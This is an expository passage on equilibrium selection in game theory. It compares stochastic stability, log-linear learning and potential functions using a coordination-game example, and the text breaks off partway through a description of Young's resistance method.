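# Stochastic Stability and Potential Functions: Two Ways to Explain Which Equilibrium Learning Selects

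## Learning models and games with several equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome for each person depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and one can be much better for everybody than another. Equilibrium selection is the problem of explaining which one people end up at. One approach is to study how people learn as they play the same game many times, adjust to what others have been doing, and settle into a pattern of play. Stochastic stability and potential functions are two methods for working out which pattern that will be.

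### Equilibrium and coordination

Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, uses traffic lights as a simple example of a game with several equilibria. Stopping on red and going on green is sensible as long as other drivers do it, but the reverse would be just as sensible if everyone did that. Games in which players do best by doing what the others do are called coordination games, and Mailath suggests thinking of a social convention as an equilibrium of such a game.

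*Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) defines Nash and strict equilibrium for symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same strategies and the same payoff function. Let A(i, j) be the payoff from choosing strategy i against an opponent who chooses j. Both players choosing i is a Nash equilibrium if A(i, i) ≥ A(j, i) for every other strategy j. The equilibrium is strict if A(i, i) > A(j, i) for every other j, so a player who switches alone does worse.

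### The running example

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses a coordination game with two strategies, 1 and 2. The table shows a player's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Player plays 2 | 4 | 6 |

If both play 1, a player who switches alone reduces their payoff from 8 to 4. If both play 2, a player who switches alone reduces their payoff from 6 to 0. So there are two strict equilibria, all-1 and all-2. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. Either strategy then earns 4.8 on average, so this equilibrium isn't strict. A population near it tends to move away from it, because a small surplus of one strategy makes that strategy the better choice and draws more players in.

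All-1 is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives every player more than all-2 does. But a sensible player might not choose strategy 1, since the best choice depends on what the player expects opponents to do. If a share q of opponents play 2, strategy 1 earns 8(1 − q) on average and strategy 2 earns 4(1 − q) + 6q = 4 + 2q. These are equal at q = 0.4, so strategy 2 is the best reply when more than 40 percent of opponents play it. A player who thinks an opponent is equally likely to play either strategy should therefore choose 2, which earns 5 on average against 4 for strategy 1. All-2 is the risk-dominant equilibrium because strategy 2 is the best reply over the larger range of beliefs.

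A player comparing the two strategies needs to know only the loss from leaving all-1 while everyone else stays (8 − 4 = 4) and the loss from leaving all-2 while everyone else stays (6 − 0 = 6). *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) uses this to treat every such game as equivalent to a simpler one, which here pays 4 for matching on strategy 1, 6 for matching on strategy 2 and nothing for a mismatch. The advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 2 is 4(1 − q) − 6q in both versions. But all-2 is the better equilibrium for everybody in the simpler version, whereas all-1 is better in the original, where it pays 8 and all-2 pays 6. This difference doesn't affect a learner who only compares strategies against what others are currently doing, because no single player ever gets to choose between the two equilibria.

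There are still arguments for expecting all-1. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both kinds of dominance, argued in 1988 that players should easily coordinate on an equilibrium they all prefer, though Harsanyi switched to risk dominance as the criterion in 1995. Two people who could talk beforehand would probably also agree on strategy 1. Mailath reports Robert Aumann's worry that a promise to play 1 carries no information if the player gains from the other's choosing 1 whatever he himself intends to do. With these payoffs, though, a player who secretly means to play 2 has no reason to lie, because he earns 6 if the other plays 2 and only 4 if the other plays 1. A large population of strangers, however, has no chance to make such an agreement.

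### A population that learns

The definition of equilibrium doesn't explain how players come to have correct expectations of one another. When a game has several equilibria, one player may choose 1 because he expects 1 while the other chooses 2 because she expects 2, so their choices together are not an equilibrium even though each is part of one. Mailath reviews the usual justifications for assuming equilibrium and finds learning the least problematic. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Wallace and Young, 2015) describes an equilibrium in a learning model as a point where a population comes to rest, which doesn't require anyone to have reasoned their way there.

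These models began in biology, where strategies represented inherited traits and payoffs represented reproductive success. As Sandholm recounts, economists found that nearly the same mathematics describes people who revise their choices. They kept some of the biological vocabulary, so many papers call a mistake a mutation.

In a small example, ten players each pick one of two strategies and use it against all nine others. Each period, one randomly chosen player looks at what the other nine are doing and switches to the other strategy if it would earn more. This rule, called best-reply learning, is deliberately naive because the player assumes that the others will keep their current strategies, even though they can revise theirs too.

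The process can be described by its state, the number of players on strategy 2, which runs from 0 (all-1) to 10 (all-2). Forty percent of nine opponents is 3.6, so 2 is the best reply when at least four of the other nine play it. In states 0 to 3, players of 1 stay and players of 2 switch to 1 at the first opportunity, so the number of 2s can only fall. From state 5 upwards it can only rise. In state 4, a player of 1 sees four others on 2 and wants to switch, while a player of 2 sees only three and also wants to switch. The population therefore goes to all-2 if the first player to revise is on 1, which has probability 0.6, and to all-1 if that player is on 2, which has probability 0.4.

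So the population always reaches a strict equilibrium, and quickly. It takes about 23 revisions on average to get from state 5 to all-2 and about 18 to get from state 3 to all-1, most of them spent waiting for the last few players to get their turn. Which equilibrium the population reaches depends on where it starts. If every starting state is equally likely, it ends at all-1 in 40 percent of cases.

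The timing of revisions hardly matters here. Bergin and Lipman let everybody revise at once, and the only difference is at state 4, where all ten players switch together, leaving six playing 2, and then everyone moves to 2. The outcome can also depend on the starting point when players don't use best replies. In the open textbook chapter *Analysis of these models*, players in a coordination game copy someone else when that person has just earned more. Matching on one strategy pays 1, and matching on the other pays 2. A hundred such players also end up all using the same strategy, and the chance that it is the better one depends on how many used it at the start.

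Mailath finds this dependence on history attractive, and it is an attractive way to describe conventions. But it leaves the prediction incomplete, because someone who doesn't know the history can't tell which equilibrium to expect.

### Markov chains and long-run shares

A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. In the ten-player example, state 3 leads to state 2 with probability 0.3, the chance that one of the three players using 2 gets to revise, and otherwise the state stays the same. The transition matrix lists these probabilities for every pair of states. Kehagias (2025), in *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players*, writes out such matrices for several games and revision rules.

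A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once it has entered, and within which it can get from any state to any other. In the example, learning without mistakes has two recurrent classes, one containing only state 0 and the other only state 10. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of states from which learning leads to it. The basin of all-1 is states 0 to 3 and the basin of all-2 is states 5 to 10, with state 4 on the boundary. A recurrent class need not be an equilibrium. For example, if only two people play, both revise in every period, and they start mismatched, each switches to what the other was doing and they go on swapping forever.

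If players occasionally make mistakes, meaning choices that aren't best replies, the population can get from any state to any other, given enough time. All states then form a single recurrent class, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. The stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the process spends in each state.

A chain with two states is enough to show how this works, and it isn't far from the truth: when mistakes are rare, as Bergin and Lipman point out, the population is nearly always at all-1 or all-2 and only briefly in between. Let a be the probability, in any period, that a population at all-1 moves to all-2, and b the probability of the reverse. Let x be the long-run share of time at all-1. For this share to persist, the time at all-1 must consist of periods in which the population was there already and stayed, plus periods in which it has just arrived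 from all-2:

x = x(1 − a) + (1 − x)b.

This simplifies to xa = (1 − x)b, which means departures balance arrivals, so x = b/(a + b). With a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the population spends a third of its time at all-1 and two thirds at all-2. This matches the average lengths of stay, which are 1/0.02 = 50 periods at all-1 and 1/0.01 = 100 periods at all-2. In the ten-player process with mistakes, the long-run share of time spent in each state is also the probability of finding the population there at a distant date. *Analysis of these models* notes that a single, long enough simulation will therefore estimate these probabilities.

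Without mistakes, a and b are both zero, so the equation reads x = x and every value of x solves it. The long-run outcome then depends on history. With mistakes, there is exactly one solution, however small a and b are, and it depends only on their ratio. Suppose a = ε and b = ε², where the small number ε measures how often mistakes happen. Then x, the share of time at all-1, is ε/(1 + ε), which is 9 percent when ε is 0.1 and 1 percent when ε is 0.01. As ε goes to zero, so does this share, and all-2 is the only stochastically stable state, meaning the only one that keeps a positive share. If instead a = ε and b = 2ε, the share at all-1 is two thirds for every ε, and both states are stochastically stable. A constant factor between the two probabilities changes the shares, but a share goes to zero only if the probabilities shrink at different rates.

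### Convergence and selection

Mailath separates the question of whether people come to play a Nash equilibrium (convergence) from the question of which one they come to play (selection). A good answer to one may not help with the other. In the ten-player example, best-reply learning converges from every starting point, but which equilibrium it reaches depends entirely on history.

Learning can also fail to converge. Mailath concluded in 1998 that learning leads to Nash equilibrium in a range of settings, with qualifications. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) cites a theorem that no uncoupled learning rule (one where players adjust without using each other's payoffs) reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, some rules lead to equilibrium on average over time, while actual play keeps changing.

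Selection is harder to settle in coordination games than elsewhere because the usual ways of ruling out equilibria don't apply. These are refinements, extra conditions that exclude equilibria resting on implausible behaviour, such as threats nobody would carry out. Strict equilibria meet these conditions, and both equilibria of the running example are strict. Selection can also depend on features of the players that don't change the two strict equilibria. For games of this form, *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds a critical value for the number that describes players' attitude to risk. Above it, all-1 is stochastically stable in a large enough population. Below it, all-2 is the stable equilibrium because its strategy has the better worst case. Strategy 2 never earns less than 4, while strategy 1 can earn nothing.

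Stochastic stability selects among equilibria by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes, then finding which states keep positive probability in the stationary distribution as mistakes become vanishingly rare. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that in symmetric two-strategy games with two strict equilibria, large populations end up at the risk-dominant one. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved a general theorem for computing stochastically stable states by comparing trees of transitions. In the running example, the stochastically stable state is all-2, although everyone would be better off at all-1. Potential functions start from the payoffs. In some games, every outcome can be assigned a number, its potential, that rises whenever a player gains by switching alone. When players revise one at a time,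 the potential rises until nobody can improve, which explains convergence. It doesn't yet explain selection, because the potential in the running example has two local maxima and a population can get stuck at the lower one. But Sandholm, in *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, shows that when players choose with a particular kind of noise, a large population spends most of its time near the state with the highest potential, which in the running example is again all-2.

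Bergin and Lipman object that the mistake rates determine which equilibrium is selected. In the two-state chain, the result depends on how fast a and b go to zero. More generally, they prove that for any stationary distribution of the process without mistakes, there are small mistake rates, varying by state, that bring long-run behaviour arbitrarily close to it. Such variation is plausible because at all-1 everyone earns 8, the highest payoff in the game, and has little reason to experiment, while players at all-2 might try strategy 1 in the hope that others will follow. Mailath accepts the theorem but notes that if the chance of a mistake depends only on the payoff difference between the two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected. The disagreement is then about which mistakes real learners make, though the designer of a learning algorithm can choose its mistake rates.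 *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) reports limited understanding of how an algorithm's design affects the equilibrium it reaches. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, make players explore less as their payoffs rise, and adjust how exploration falls with payoff to influence which equilibrium emerges.

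## The case for potential functions

A game's potential is a number that rises whenever a player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The players don't need to know or care about it, but anyone who tracks it can tell where a series of selfish changes will lead.

Part of the appeal of potential functions is that they fill two gaps left by Nash's theorem. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but players may have to randomise in that equilibrium, and the proof gives no way of finding it. In many applications each player has to pick one definite strategy, such as a route or a site for a shop, and an equilibrium in definite strategies (a pure equilibrium) may not exist. Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, point out that a potential guarantees a pure equilibrium, and that the proof also gives a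 way of finding one, which is to let players improve their strategies one at a time until nobody can.

### Exact and ordinal potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory in 1996. Let s be an outcome, meaning a list of strategies with one for each player. Let t be an outcome that differs from s only in player i's strategy, and let uᵢ be player i's payoff. A function P on outcomes is an exact potential if, for every player and every such pair,

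uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = P(t) − P(s).

P is an ordinal potential if P(t) is greater than P(s) exactly when uᵢ(t) is greater than uᵢ(s). An ordinal potential shows whether each player gains or loses, and an exact potential also shows by how much. Adding a constant to a potential makes no difference, because only changes in its value matter.

We can set the exact potential of the running example to 0 when the players choose different strategies. If the player on strategy 2 switches to 1, that player's payoff rises from 4 to 8, so the potential of all-1 must be 4. If instead the player on strategy 1 switches to 2, that player's payoff rises from 0 to 6, so the potential of all-2 must be 6. These potentials are the payoffs of the simpler game from the previous section, where both players always earn the same payoff and that payoff is the potential.

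All-2 has the higher potential even though both players prefer all-1, because a potential reflects only how a player's switch changes that player's own payoff. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, makes this precise by splitting a game into component games, each with its own set of active players, whose choices affect the payoffs in that component. A game has a potential if and only if, in every component, all the active players have the same payoff function. The potential is then the sum of these shared functions. In the running example, a player who chooses 1 rather than 2 raises the other player's payoff by 3, averaged over the other's two strategies. This benefit isn't part of the potential, since the other player is passive in that component, but it is why all-1 is better for both players.

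### Congestion games

Robert Rosenthal found the best-known potential function in 1973, for games now called congestion games. In these games, players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and the payoff from using a resource depends only on how many players use it.

Suppose three drivers each choose between a north road and a south road. The north road takes 10 minutes with one driver on it, 20 with two and 30 with three. The south road takes 18, 21 and 24 minutes. Each driver's payoff is minus the travel time. Rosenthal's potential is minus the sum, over both roads, of the travel times with one driver, with two, and so on up to the number on that road.

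| Drivers on north road | Time on north road | Time on south road | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 24 | −(18 + 21 + 24) = −63 |
| 1 | 10 | 21 | −(10 + 18 + 21) = −49 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | −(10 + 20 + 18) = −48 |
| 3 | 30 | – | −(10 + 20 + 30) = −60 |

A driver who joins a road adds their travel time there to that road's sum, and a driver who leaves subtracts theirs. For example, if one driver is on the north road and another moves there from the south road, the second driver saves a minute (20 instead of 21) and the potential rises by 1. The potential is highest with two drivers north and one south, and no driver wants to move from there.

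The drivers' total travel time at that equilibrium is 58 minutes. It would be 52 minutes with one driver going north and two going south, so in this game too the outcome with the highest potential isn't the best one for the group.

Rosenthal's sum works because drivers care how many others are on a road but not who they are. Alimi and colleagues found a potential for games where players also care who the others are. In one such game, bakers want to be where there are many millers per baker, and millers want the opposite. The potential is the logarithm of the number of ways the bakers and millers at each location could line up, treating people of the same trade as identical. This number rises exactly when the person who moves gains. In one of their examples, the first location has five bakers and seven millers, and the second has three of each. There are 792 possible line-ups at the first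 location and 20 at the second, or 15,840 combinations. If a baker moves from the second location to the first, the number of millers per baker he faces rises from 1 to 7/6, and the number of combinations rises to 17,160.

### A test for a potential

A game can be tested for an exact potential using four-step cycles. In each cycle, two players move between two strategies each: the first player switches, then the second, then the first switches back, then the second switches back. If the game has an exact potential, the payoff changes of the player who switches at each step must sum to zero, because play ends where it began. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that a game has an exact potential if this sum is zero for every such cycle. *Population Games* (Blume 1995) notes that longer closed paths can be built from four-step ones, which is why checking four-step cycles is enough.

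In the running example, suppose play starts at all-1. The first player switches to 2 and loses 4, the second follows and gains 6, the first goes back to 1 and loses 6, and the second goes back and gains 4. These changes sum to zero. The same is true in every symmetric game with two players and two strategies, so all these games have exact potentials.

*Dynamics in near-potential games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) gives a pair of games that fail the test. Each cell of the table lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

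| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

If both players start on A and take turns switching, with the row player first, the switching player's payoff changes by +1, +2, −θ and +1 around the cycle. These changes add up to 4 − θ. When θ is 0.1, the total is 3.9 rather than zero, so there is no exact potential. There is still an ordinal potential, because every improvement moves up the following order of outcomes: row A and column B, both on A, row B and column A, both on B. When θ is −0.1, all four changes are gains, so players who take turns improving go round the cycle forever. There is then no ordinal potential either, because no function can rise at every step of a path that returns to its start.

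### Improvement has to end

Suppose a finite game has an ordinal potential, and players change strategy one at a time, only when they gain by it. Each change raises the potential, so the players can never return to an outcome they have left. Because the number of outcomes is finite, the changes must stop. They stop only where no player can gain by switching alone, which is a pure equilibrium.

The proof doesn't depend on how players find their improvements or whose turn it is. They don't need to choose the best available strategy or know each other's payoffs. In the road example, three drivers who start on the south road reach an equilibrium after two moves, whichever drivers move. Sometimes the potential also limits how long the path can be. In the games with bakers and millers, Alimi and colleagues show that the number of steps grows no faster than the cube of the number of players.

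Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse. If every sequence of one-at-a-time improvements in a finite game ends, then the game has a generalised ordinal potential, a function that rises with every improvement but may also rise when the player who switches is indifferent. One such function scores each outcome by the number of other outcomes from which some sequence of improvements leads to it. If a player improves by moving from s to t, then every outcome that leads to s also leads to t, and so does s itself, which doesn't count towards its own score. The score of t is therefore higher by at least 1. So this kind of learning always ends exactly when the game has such a function.

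But the argument doesn't show which equilibrium the improvements lead to. In the two-player running example, a single switch from either equilibrium lowers the potential to 0, so players who never make mistakes stay at whichever equilibrium they reach. If they start with different actions, the outcome depends on which player revises first.

The same is true of the ten-player example. If each player's payoff is the average over the other nine, the potential is the sum of the two-player potentials over all 45 pairs, divided by nine. It is 20 at all-1, falls to its minimum of 10.7 at state 4, where four players are on strategy 2, and rises to 30 at all-2. State 4 is also the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

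When players interact only with neighbours, there can be many more states where play gets stuck. Blume (1993), *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studies players on a square grid who each play against their four nearest neighbours and always choose a best reply. If a strategy is the best reply whenever at least one neighbour uses it, two adjacent players using it eventually convert everyone. Strategy 2 in the running example is the best reply only when more than 40 percent of neighbours use it, which means at least two of the four. A square block of four players on 2, surrounded by players on 1, therefore stays as it is, because each member of the block has two neighbours on 2 while each player beside the block has only one. This state is a local maximum of the potential, with both strategies in use.

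### Log-linear learning

To get from convergence to selection, the players need some way of leaving a local maximum. Blume introduced log-linear learning to game theory in 1993 for this kind of population. Each player has an alarm clock that goes off at random moments, and the player reconsiders when it does. Two clocks never go off at the same instant, so players revise one at a time. The player who revises chooses strategy a with probability

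exp(uᵢ(a)/τ) / [sum over all strategies b of exp(uᵢ(b)/τ)],

where uᵢ(a) is the payoff from a given what the others are doing now, and τ is the noise level. At very high noise the player picks almost at random. As τ goes to zero, the player almost always chooses a best reply.

This is logit choice, and under it players are less likely to make mistakes that cause larger losses. In the running example at noise 1, a player whose opponent is playing 1 loses 4 by choosing 2, and makes this mistake with probability 1.8 percent. A player whose opponent is playing 2 loses 6 by choosing 1, and makes this mistake with probability 0.25 percent. At noise 0.5, the probabilities fall to about 0.03 percent and 0.0006 percent.

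Every outcome can now follow from every other, so there is a unique stationary distribution. In a game with an exact potential P, it has a simple form: the long-run share of time at outcome s is

π(s) = exp(P(s)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(P/τ) over all outcomes, which makes the shares add up to 1.

The proof uses detailed balance, which requires that for every pair of outcomes s and t, the flow from s to t (the share of time spent at s multiplied by the probability of moving from s to t) equals the flow from t to s. Arrivals then match departures at every outcome, so the shares stay constant.

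Suppose s and t differ only in player i's strategy, and there are n players, each equally likely to revise. The move from s to t happens when player i gets the turn, with probability 1/n, and chooses the strategy in t. Let D be the denominator in player i's choice probability. It depends only on what the others are doing, so it is the same at s and at t. The two flows are

from s to t: exp(P(s)/τ)/Z × 1/n × exp(uᵢ(t)/τ)/D

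from t to s: exp(P(t)/τ)/Z × 1/n × exp(uᵢ(s)/τ)/D.

These are equal if P(s) + uᵢ(t) = P(t) + uᵢ(s), which rearranges to uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = P(t) − P(s), the definition of an exact potential. If s and t differ in the strategies of two or more players, there is no direct move in either direction, so both flows are zero. Detailed balance therefore holds for every pair, and the formula is correct.

Blume also shows that this works only if the game has a potential. Under logit choice, the product of the probabilities of the four moves in a four-step cycle, divided by the product for the reverse cycle, equals exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the sum of the movers' payoff changes. Detailed balance requires this ratio to be 1, so Δ must be zero, which is Monderer and Shapley's test. In the game of Candogan and colleagues, Δ is about 4, so at τ = 1 the four moves in one direction are together about 50 times as likely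 as the four in the other, and play tends to circulate.

### The formula in the running example

With two players at noise 1, the weights are exp(4) = 54.6 for all-1, exp(6) = 403.4 for all-2 and 1 for each of the two mismatched outcomes. The share of time spent in each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of the weights, 460. The same method works at other noise levels.

| Noise level | All-1 | All-2 | Mismatched |
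|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.1% | 68.1% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 87.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.001% |

The ratio of time at all-2 to time at all-1 is exp(2/τ), because the potentials differ by 2. This ratio grows without limit as the noise falls to zero, so all-2 is the only stochastically stable state. In general, log-linear learning in a game with an exact potential selects the outcome with the highest potential. If several outcomes tie for the highest, the process spends equal time at each.

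A bigger population makes selection much sharper at the same noise level. With ten players, the potentials of 20 and 30 give a ratio of exp(10) at noise 1, so the population spends about 22,000 times as long at all-2 as at all-1. It spends 97.5 percent of the time at all-2 and nearly all the rest with a single player on strategy 1.

### What the potential adds

Stochastic stability usually describes only the limit as the noise goes to zero, but the formula also gives the shares at noise levels such as 2 or 0.5. An analyst who thinks that people make frequent mistakes can use the shares in the first row of the table as a prediction.

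The potential also ranks all outcomes, and the ranking is the same at every noise level. Comparing two outcomes takes one subtraction. Young's theorem instead requires comparing trees of transitions between recurrent classes. With ten classes, 100 million trees lead to each one, although algorithms can find the smallest without listing them all. Finding the best outcome with a potential can still be hard, because the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, note that maximising a general potential is an NP-complete problem, for which no fast method is known.

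The players don't have to agree about which equilibrium is better. Maddux and colleagues give an example with two equilibria, one paying 5 to the row player and 2 to the column player, the other paying 1 and 4. The potential is 4 at the first and 2 at the second. At noise 1, log-linear learning spends 87 percent of the time at the first and 12 percent at the second. Maddux and colleagues call the equilibrium with the highest potential "efficient", which fits when the potential measures something everyone wants. In the running example, though, the "efficient" equilibrium is all-2, where everyone earns less.

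The potential also carries over to networks. If players interact only with their neighbours, the potential is the sum of the two-player potentials over all neighbouring pairs. In the running example, a pair's potential is at most 6, and every pair reaches 6 at all-2, so all-2 has the highest potential on every network. Blume contrasts this with games in which players want to differ from their neighbours, where the outcome with the highest potential depends on who is connected to whom. For example, if a central player has four neighbours who aren't connected to each other, the potential is highest when those four choose the same action and the central player chooses the opposite one.

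Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks*, interpret the formula as the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all the ways to divide time among the outcomes, the stationary distribution maximises the average potential plus τ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the time is. In the running example at noise 1, spending all the time at all-2 scores 6. The stationary distribution scores 6.13 because its greater spread outweighs its slightly lower average potential.

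Akyol and Vasconcelos use this to work out what happens when players learn their neighbours' choices through unreliable links. They study games that pay the same for matching on either strategy. If each message is wrong with probability p, and players respond to the average payoff over possible errors, the formula still holds with the potential multiplied by 1 − 2p. An error rate of 25 percent therefore has the same effect as doubling the noise level. If players instead treat one unreliable message as the truth, detailed balance generally fails and no such formula holds exactly, though this one is a good approximation when the noise is high.

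### What the formula requires

The proof assumes an exact potential, logit choice and one player revising at a time. In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) note that computing the stationary distribution explicitly requires a highly structured environment, and ask how much of that structure is needed just to select the outcome with the highest potential.

An ordinal potential is enough for the convergence proof but not for the formula. Suppose one player in the running example has payoffs a hundred times as large. Every best reply stays the same, so one-at-a-time improvement still converges. But the payoff changes around the four-step cycle no longer cancel, and at a given noise level that player makes far fewer mistakes than the other. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) shows that logit choice can fail to select the outcome with the highest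 potential once a game lacks an exact potential. A small departure from an exact potential needn't matter much, since Candogan and colleagues prove that a game close to one with an exact potential has a similar stationary distribution.

The proof uses the exponentials in logit choice, which turn differences in payoff into ratios of probabilities. Some other choice rules also have closed formulas, with their own potentials, but uniform mistakes don't fit the logit formula because their probability doesn't depend on how much payoff the player loses by making them.

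Revising one at a time matters because each move then changes only one player's payoff comparison. If both players can switch at once, the process can jump directly between all-1 and all-2, and the equation for the two flows doesn't cover that jump. How often each player revises doesn't matter, because if player i revises with probability αᵢ instead of 1/n, αᵢ appears in both flows and cancels. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) finds that, at high noise, these frequencies have a first-order effect on the stationary distribution only when the game has no exact potential.

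The noise also has to persist. Blume stresses that a population with a little noise never settles down, because it leaves the risk-dominant equilibrium infinitely often and keeps coming back. The formula gives shares of time, which can take a very long time to emerge when the noise is low. Blume's selection result still holds if the noise fades slowly enough, but a population that starts at all-1 may never leave if it fades too quickly.

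## The case for stochastic stability

Stochastic stability gives less detail than the formula for log-linear learning, but it requires much less. An analyst who only wants to know which states play still spends a positive share of time in as mistakes become rare can often find out by counting the mistakes needed to get from one equilibrium to another.

### From shocks to mistakes

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population using it drives out any rare alternative. Both strategies in the running example meet this condition, because a few players using the other strategy earn less than everyone else, so the condition doesn't select between all-1 and all-2. Foster and Young (1990) pointed out in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the condition also fails to capture long-run stability in a population exposed to random shocks. The population recovers from one small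 shock, but if the shocks never stop, eventually enough of them arrive in the same direction, faster than the population can recover, to carry it into another basin of attraction.

Foster and Young added continuous shocks to the replicator equation, a standard model in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. Imhof believes they were the first to do so. In a simplified version, the share q of players on strategy 2 changes at speed f(q), plus random shocks of constant strength σ. The long-run chance of finding the population near q is proportional to exp(2F(q)/σ²), where F(q) is the integral of f from 0 to q. As the shocks get weaker, the population spends nearly all its time where F is highest, which is how the model selects an equilibrium.

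Suppose q falls at speed 1 below the threshold of 0.4 and rises at speed 1 above it. Then F is 0 at all-1, −0.4 at the threshold and 0.2 at all-2, so the population spends most of its time near all-2. Now suppose players abandon strategy 2 twice as fast as they abandon strategy 1. F is then −0.8 at the threshold and −0.2 at all-2, so the population spends most of its time near all-1. The payoffs and the game's potential are the same in both cases. F plays a similar role to the potential, but it depends on how fast people adjust, which an analyst will rarely know.

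Two 1993 papers, one by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and the other by Young, moved the randomness from the population to the individual. In their models, populations are finite and individual players occasionally make mistakes. The speed of adjustment then stops mattering, because selection depends on how many players have to make mistakes before the others' best replies change.

### Counting mistakes

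In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, learning only has to increase the number of players using the currently better strategy each period, by any amount, until everyone uses it. After each period's adjustment, each player, independently and with a small probability, drops their strategy and picks one at random.

Suppose the ten players of the running example all revise in every period, and each makes a mistake with probability ε. If three players at all-1 choose strategy 2 by mistake, the population is still in the basin of all-1, and everyone returns to 1 in the next period. If four do, the population moves to state 4, which leads to all-2, so it takes four mistakes to upset all-1. Six mistakes at all-2 also lead to state 4, from which the population returns to all-2, so it takes seven mistakes to upset all-2.

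The chance that exactly four of ten players make a mistake in the same period is about 210ε⁴, and the chance that exactly seven do is about 120ε⁷. These are the probabilities a and b of the two-state chain in the first section, so the share of time at all-1, b/(a + b), is about 0.57ε³. If players make mistakes 1 percent of the time, the population spends less than a millionth of its time at all-1. This share goes to zero as ε does, so all-2 is the only stochastically stable state.

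If players revise one at a time, the mistake counts are four and six. Six mistakes at all-2 again leave four players on 2, but from there the next reviser can move the population toward either equilibrium. The order of revision slightly changes the counts but doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected.

### The tree lemma

With three or more resting places, the population can move between two of them through a third, so the two-state formula no longer applies. A lemma that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell used in their work on randomly disturbed systems covers any finite number of states.

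Take a Markov chain in which every state can lead to every other, and let P(x, y) be the probability of moving from x to y in one period. A tree rooted at x is a set of arrows between states in which x has no outgoing arrow, every other state has exactly one, and following the arrows from any state leads to x. The weight of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its arrows. Let w(x) be the sum of the weights of all trees rooted at x. By the lemma, the long-run share of time at x is w(x) divided by the sum of w over all states.

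With two states, the only tree rooted at all-1 is the arrow from all-2 to all-1, which has weight b, and the only tree rooted at all-2 has weight a. The share at all-1 is therefore b/(a + b), as before. With three states there are three trees for each root, and

w(1) = P(2, 1)P(3, 1) + P(2, 1)P(3, 2) + P(3, 1)P(2, 3).

To prove the lemma, it is enough to show that arrivals at every state x balance departures when the shares are proportional to w:

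w(x) × [sum over y ≠ x of P(x, y)] = sum over y ≠ x of w(y)P(y, x).

Both sides of the equation equal the total weight of all the diagrams in which every state has exactly one outgoing arrow and the arrows form exactly one loop, which passes through x. Removing the arrow that leaves x turns such a diagram into a tree rooted at x, and adding any arrow out of x to any tree rooted at x produces such a diagram, so the total weight is the left-hand side. If the loop's arrow into x comes from y, removing it leaves a tree rooted at y, and adding the arrow from y to x to any tree rooted at y produces such a diagram, so the total weight is also the right-hand side. Since the chain has only one stationary distribution, the shares must be proportional to w.

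The lemma gives exact results for ten players who revise one at a time. The number of 2s changes by at most one per period, so each state has a single tree, in which every arrow points one step towards the root. The tree rooted at all-2 contains four mistakes and six best replies, and the tree rooted at all-1 contains six mistakes and four best replies. Each step also depends on the chance of picking a player whose switch would produce it, but the product of these chances is the same in both trees, so they cancel. The ratio of time spent at all-2 to time spent at all-1 is therefore (1 − ε)²/ε².

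| Probability of a mistake | Time at all-2 | Time at all-1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.4% | 0.43% | 81 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 0.009% | 9,801 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.0001% | 998,001 |

At a mistake rate of 10 percent, the population is exactly at all-2 only a third of the time, because somebody has usually just made a mistake. It is still in the basin of all-2 nearly 99 percent of the time.

### Resistance and stochastic potential

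Most models have too many trees to list. If ten players could move from any state to any other in one period, the eleven states would have more than two billion trees for each root. Young's theorem in *The Evolution of Conventions* makes the calculation much smaller by using only the recurrent classes of learning without mistakes.

The theorem applies when, as ε shrinks, the probability of each possible move shrinks in proportion to some power of ε. This power is the move's resistance. A move that can happen without a mistake has resistance 0, and one that needs three simultaneous mistakes has resistance 3 if every mistake has probability ε. The method then has five steps:

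1. Write learning without mistakes as a Markov chain and find its recurrent classes.
2. Add mistakes, so that every state can lead to every other. The probabilities must approach those of step 1 as ε goes to zero.
3. For each ordered pair of recurrent classes, find the path from one to the other with the least total resistance.
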